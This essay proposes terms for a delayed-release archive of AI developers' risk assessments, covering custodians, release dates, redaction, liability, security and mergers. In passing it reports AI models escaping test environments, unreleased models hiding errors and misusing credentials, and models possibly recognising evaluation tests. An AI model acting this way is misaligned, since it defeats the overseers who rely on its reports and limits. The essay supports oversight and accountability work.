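AI systems now draft reports, summarise meetings and grade tests, so a growing share of records has no human author. The US National Archives addressed this for federal agencies in August 2026, in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. AI companies face the same problem, though they don't have to follow the guidance.

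Under the guidance, whether AI-generated material is an official record depends on whether staff rely on it for a decision, circulate it or use it in official business. An employee who asks a chatbot some early questions for a report but never uses the answers has probably created no record. An AI summary of a meeting is probably a record if staff circulate it or use it as the official account.

The National Archives also lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records, which are used to make a later record, as soon as the later one exists. This rule suits rough drafts of routine letters, but a developer that applied it to evaluations could delete the transcripts once a grader had produced the scores, then the scores once an AI system had summarised them in a risk assessment. The guidance lists separate schedules for records of testing and evaluating AI tools, so agencies would not necessarily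 treat test results this way.

The Army took a broader approach a year earlier. According to Edwards (2025), in *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA*, a memo signed in 2025 by the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, requires staff to keep prompts and AI-generated content as official records. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) covers every stage of an exchange, including successive versions. This rule keeps far more material that will never be needed, but staff don't have to guess in advance which prompts will matter.

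For a risk assessment, the Army's rule fits better. If an AI system drafted the passage that calls a danger "unlikely", a later reader needs to know which model wrote it, what instructions and test results it was given, and whether a person changed the wording. An AI-written summary of a release meeting is harder to check, because the software may play down an objection that one engineer raised briefly and then dropped. Later readers won't be able to detect this unless the company also keeps the recording or a full transcript.

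## Terms for a delayed-release archive of AI risk assessments

An archive of AI risk assessments has to settle its terms before it accepts the first file. Staff write with particular readers in mind, and the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that a known release date changes what people prepare and which questions they ask aloud. A developer that could renegotiate the terms later would have the most reason to do so over the files that outsiders most need to see.

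### Who holds the file

| Custodian | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Already has the file, so nobody makes extra copies | Can lose it or restrict access, as UCSF accused British American Tobacco of doing |
| A regulator | Can act on the file at once and demand what is missing | May hide its own mistakes, as the Atomic Energy Commission did |
| A national archive | Has trained staff and a legal duty to preserve | Long review queues, and rules that a new government can change |
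| A university library | Independent, and used to serving readers | Cannot compel anyone to deposit files |
| An escrow agent | Releases a sealed file when a set condition is met | Follows its contract without asking whether the file is complete |

Escrow is common in the software business. A customer that depends on a supplier's program may require the supplier to deposit the source code with a neutral firm, which hands it over if the supplier goes out of business. An escrow agent could similarly hold AI risk assessments and release them on an agreed date.

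A university can't guarantee that a file will stay closed. From 2001 Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, who understood that the tapes would stay closed until they died. In 2011 American prosecutors subpoenaed some of them for the British authorities. The courts largely sided with the prosecutors, and the college had to hand over recordings. An AI archive would run the same risk unless a statute protected it.

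The assessments would be safer with two custodians than with one. The developer could keep the working file, and a library could hold an encrypted copy that its staff could not read. A public body could publish the index. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) offers a model for that index. It examines the lists that federal agencies publish of their own uses of AI, where a new release can replace the last one without explanation. It recommends permanent identifiers, a log of every change, and separate labels for a blank answer, a pending update and an answer that the law allows an agency to withhold. With these features, the archive's index would show when an entry had been removed.

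### When it opens

A fixed term is the simplest trigger for release and the hardest to manipulate, but it applies the same delay to every document in the file. An event such as a model's retirement follows the danger more closely, because details of how someone bypassed a model's safeguards matter most while customers still use it. However, the developer chooses when to retire a model, and a shelved model that never went into service can't be retired. A review panel can consider each document separately, but without enforceable deadlines it may build up a backlog like that of the American appeals panel, which has more than 1,200 cases in its queue.

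An archive could combine fixed release dates with review by a panel. Each document would open on its release date unless the panel had already extended the closure, for a stated reason and period. Only material as dangerous as weapon designs would need to stay closed until the panel approved its release.

The term should start when the company makes its decision, so that it also covers shelved models. Companies should deposit some records even earlier. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) recommends that companies state before training what capabilities and risks they predict, and which teams will test the model. Others could then check whether the company did what it had promised. Developers could make deposits every quarter, regardless of what they had released. This would cover models that only staff use and would add no paperwork just before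 a launch.

### What stays closed

Instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon may never become safe to publish. Security details, such as how a model escaped its test environment, become much less dangerous once nobody runs the affected systems. Trade secrets also lose value, some within months. Personal data can stay sensitive for a person's lifetime.

The developer will want to make the redactions itself. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts this if the company publishes its redaction policy and flags any redaction that makes the risk harder to judge. Outside experts with no financial stake would also have to say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, including those that followed the policy.

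*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that every AI agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, and that it stop on that date unless someone renews it. A similar rule would also suit redactions. Each redaction would have an owner, a reason and an expiry date, and the passage would be released on that date unless the developer renewed the redaction.

### Early readers and missing files

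Regulators, accident investigators and vetted researchers could read a file years before the public. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest something similar in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* for models that companies use on their own research. Regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details, while the public would get summaries. The public would also learn some facts after a short delay, such as which model family an internal model belongs to.

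A developer that chose the trusted outsiders itself would be tempted to pick friendly ones. *Focus transparency on risk reports* suggests letting any group apply under published criteria. A group might show it was serious by putting down a large deposit or collecting signatures, and its members might agree to take no pay from AI companies for five years.

The penalty for a missing file should exceed the harm a developer would expect from the release of an embarrassing one. The collapse of the Arthur Andersen conviction showed how hard it is to prove why someone destroyed a document, so the fine should not depend on intent. It could be lower for a company that reported the loss itself. Where the law requires a risk assessment, the regulator could treat a lost assessment as if it had never been written.

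### An illustration: the GPT-6.1 Astra file

The terms in this table are invented to show how the choices fit together. They start from 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the model.

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2026 | OpenAI seals the file, sends an encrypted copy to a university library and publishes an index with hash codes |
| From the same day | Federal officials and approved outside assessors may read the file at OpenAI |
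| 28 September 2028 | The test plan, pass marks and scores open |
| 28 September 2031 | The risk assessment, dissenting comments and decision memo open, naming only senior decision-makers |
| 28 September 2036 | The transcripts open, without personal data or dangerous instructions |
| Every five years after that | A panel reviews whatever is still closed |

OpenAI's own rules might not require a full file on a shelved model, because its Frontier Governance Framework applies to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. But OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes monitoring the full transcripts of Astra and similar models, and requiring an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. If OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra the same way, records of that monitoring and evaluation should exist.

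In 2028, readers would learn how far the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and reporting its actions. The archive would release the scores first because they reveal little about how to build a model. To find out whether GPT-6 Astra would have met the same standard, readers would need its file too, so the terms should cover both models.

By 2031, readers of the archive could see whether anyone had argued for releasing a shelved model. *Who Can Say No?* recommends recording who acted on an AI system's output, who could have overruled them and what happened next. The decision memo should cover the first two, and staff could add the outcome later. For a shelved model, the outcome would include whether the same faults appeared in GPT-6.2.

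If OpenAI is still using the same tests in 2028, publishing them could help later models recognise them, so the panel might hold back the test questions and release only the scores.

### Liability

Companies' lawyers would argue that an archive would preserve and eventually publish frank assessments, which are good evidence for anyone suing the developer, and that a sensible company would therefore write fewer and blander ones.

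Frank assessments are good evidence, but a court can already demand them once a relevant suit begins. An archive would also preserve files the company could otherwise have deleted, and make all of them public. Many claims would expire before a five-year or ten-year term ended, but some time limits start only when people learn what harmed them, so opening a file could set off new suits. The people harmed would welcome those suits, though the developer would see them as a drawback of the archive.

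Congress has twice accepted that fear of punishment or lawsuits keeps safety information hidden. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly escaped, but TWA's pilots did not know. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to the investigation of that crash.

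The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation, but since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent incident reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA may not ask NASA who was involved, and it gives limited immunity to people who report an incident within ten days. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to investigators, and fewer than one in five reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The system gives up accountability in exchange for candour, since readers can't find out who made a mistake or whether an employer had ignored earlier warnings.

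Congress also let the FAA protect safety information that companies submit, on terms the agency set out in *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001). The FAA must first find that the company gave the information voluntarily and that disclosure would discourage others from doing so, according to eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?* The public then can't get the information through a freedom-of-information request, and the protection has no fixed end date. The FAA may still disclose it to correct a continuing hazard or prosecute a crime, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2001). A court can also order the agency to hand it over, according to *More Protection?* in the trade magazine AviationPros.

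Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a registered patient safety organisation. In most cases, neither a court nor an injured patient can then obtain that analysis, though patients keep access to their medical records. This privilege does not expire.

Both laws reward people for volunteering information, so they are a poor fit for an archive to which developers must contribute. The supreme courts of Kentucky and Florida have refused to let hospitals use the 2005 act to shield reports that state law requires.

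Developers can't rely on judges to keep their risk assessments out of lawsuits. In 1970 a federal court in Washington kept a hospital's review of a patient's death out of a malpractice suit, and some courts later recognised a general privilege for self-criticism, though others doubted it. In 1990 the US Supreme Court refused to shield universities' confidential tenure reviews in a discrimination case. It accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought others would support their judgements with specific examples. Newcomers at the Fed responded in a similar way after 1993, bringing more data. In 1992 a federal appeals court refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews, partly because companies have good reasons to carry them out anyway.

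A narrow statute would best answer lawyers' objections to depositing assessments. It could protect the archive's copy from subpoena until its opening date while leaving the developer's own copy open to discovery, so the deposit would neither hide evidence nor create another source of it. It could also forbid employers to punish staff for what they wrote. Some writers would still be guarded, so the archive would need rules on what an assessment must contain.

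### Dangerous content

Opponents of release argue that the files should stay closed because some evaluations record a model giving real help with an attack, and nobody can take back a file once it is published.

Some of the transcripts would still be dangerous after a delay. A method for breaking into a hospital's computers stops working once the hospital replaces them, but instructions for producing dangerous bacteria would still work. The archive should treat biological instructions as American law treats nuclear weapon designs, with no automatic release. The rest of the file can usually be released without them. A reader who learns that the model succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, and that two experts judged that this would save a novice months, can understand a lot about the company's decision without learning the method.

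Reviewers will make mistakes, and a future AI model might make them worse by working out a missing step from the text around a redaction. Before releasing a file, reviewers should ask the best models available to reconstruct the redacted text, and redact more if the models succeed.

Another hazard is that AI developers could train models on the released assessments. *On closed-door AI safety research*, also on LessWrong, cites the researcher Alex Turner's worry about "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which models that read about AI systems misbehaving become more likely to misbehave themselves. Developers could filter the archive out of their training data, but the archive can't force them to. The risk is speculative, and the archive would probably add little to it, because the internet already holds a lot of fiction and research about AI misbehaving.

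### Theft of a central store

An archive that held every developer's secrets would be an attractive target for spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A national archive or university library would probably have weaker defences than an AI company.

The danger depends on putting readable files in one place, which the archive doesn't have to do. Each developer's encrypted copy could sit with a different custodian, under its own key. The archive can also split each key among several holders with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is a number k. Someone draws a curve y = k + ax + bx², with a and b chosen at random, and gives each of five holders one point on it. Any three points fix the curve and so reveal k. Two points fit a curve for every possible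 k, so two holders together learn nothing. (In practice the arithmetic uses whole numbers and remainders.)

If each of the five holders had a 10 per cent chance of losing its share to a thief over the term, the chance that thieves would get at least three shares would be 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9 per cent. They would also need the encrypted file. If each share also had a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed by accident, the same sum would give the chance that too few shares survived to open the file. Both figures assume that the holders fail independently. If all five used the same security software, one flaw in it could expose all five shares.

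Encryption that is secure today may be broken within 25 years, so a thief could copy an encrypted file now and decrypt it later. The most dangerous transcripts should therefore stay at the developer's secure site, with only their hashes stored elsewhere. The library's copy should also exclude model weights.

### Delay

A file archived now with a 25-year delay would open in 2051. If AI systems soon overtake people, it may be useless by then. "AI 2027", a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes that happening within a few years. At OpenAI's recent pace of one release about every eleven weeks, the company would make about 118 releases during the delay. But a short delay could expose secrets that still matter.

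The case against a 25-year delay is strong. Twenty-five years is the general limit for classified American government records, and nothing about an AI test score requires it. If the shortest forecasts are right, even a two-year delay is too long for the public to influence the most important decisions, and only the early readers could help. For example, an official who read the GPT-6.1 Astra file in October 2026 could have asked, before GPT-6.2's release in November, whether the new model had the same faults.

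Short delays are less of a worry for most of a file. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo roughly indicates how long one company thought a research lead was worth protecting. It is a poor guide to how long to withhold details of an unfixed flaw in a product that people still use, and some research is never published. Releasing a file in stages would work better than setting a single date, because each part could be withheld only as long as its contents were sensitive.

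### When a developer is bought or fails

SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, according to the International Business Times UK, less than a year after xAI merged with the social network X. A merged company normally inherits its predecessor's legal duties. California's SB 53 also combines the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large developer can't avoid the law by becoming a subsidiary.

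The practical danger in a merger is that files get lost as staff leave and technicians close accounts and shift documents to new systems. Within a few years there may be nobody left who knows where an old model's risk assessment is. The new owner may also have stricter secrecy rules. SpaceX, for example, is a defence contractor, and it could try to apply the secrecy practices of its defence work to files about a chatbot.

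An archive's terms should still apply to its files if the developer is sold. Before the sale closed, the buyer would check the files against the public index and sign for them. The opening dates would stay the same whatever the buyer renamed, merged or retired.

Records are harder to preserve when a company fails. A buyer may take the weights and hire the engineers but leave the paperwork behind. In an American bankruptcy, a trustee who works for the creditors may abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth, which could easily include old test records. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights, but only for as long as the company exists.

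Congress addressed a similar problem with hospital records in 2005. A trustee who can't afford to store a failed hospital's patient records must now advertise for a year, try to contact the patients and offer the records to federal agencies before destroying them. AI developers could pay the small cost of storage when they deposit each file.

### Publication, audit and whistleblowing

Immediate publication lets outsiders act while a danger is still present. OpenAI disclosed six cases in which unreleased models had misbehaved, including by hiding errors and misusing credentials, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Rival companies could immediately check their own models for the same faults. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues for much more disclosure of this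 kind, so that people could find out which research is dangerous and stop doing it. But nobody can safely publish everything immediately. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* calls for a law requiring developers to publish the frameworks they use to assess risk. Archived assessments show how a company actually made its decisions, which a framework can only describe in advance.

Auditors working under confidentiality can examine secrets too dangerous to publish and act on them straight away. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier developers, because much of the evidence is legitimately secret and needs expert interpretation. They propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, but say the top two aren't yet feasible.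 They also warn that an audit's conclusions can go out of date within days.

OpenAI has opened its offices to outside assessors, and its announcement includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Its policy proposals support California bills on independent assessment and auditor standards. The public still has to trust auditors' conclusions without seeing the evidence. An archive would let later readers see what the auditors saw and, over many audits, find out which auditing firms had missed things.

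A whistleblower can reveal what nobody wrote down or what a company left out of its file. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) asks companies to disclose how they handle risks from unreleased models, and calls for much stronger whistleblower protection so that the public can tell whether companies follow those policies. But a whistleblower usually knows only some of the facts and has to notice that something is wrong. An archive would also keep records of routine decisions that looked harmless at the time, which no whistleblower would have reported.

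Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India shows how auditing, immediate publication and archiving could work together. The public learned from a former employee that the test had skipped OpenAI's safety review. An auditor comparing approvals with deployments could have caught the missing review before any journalist heard of it. Under a rule of immediate publication, Indian users would have known which model they were talking to. An archive would have kept the approvals and deployment logs, so people could still work out who knew what.
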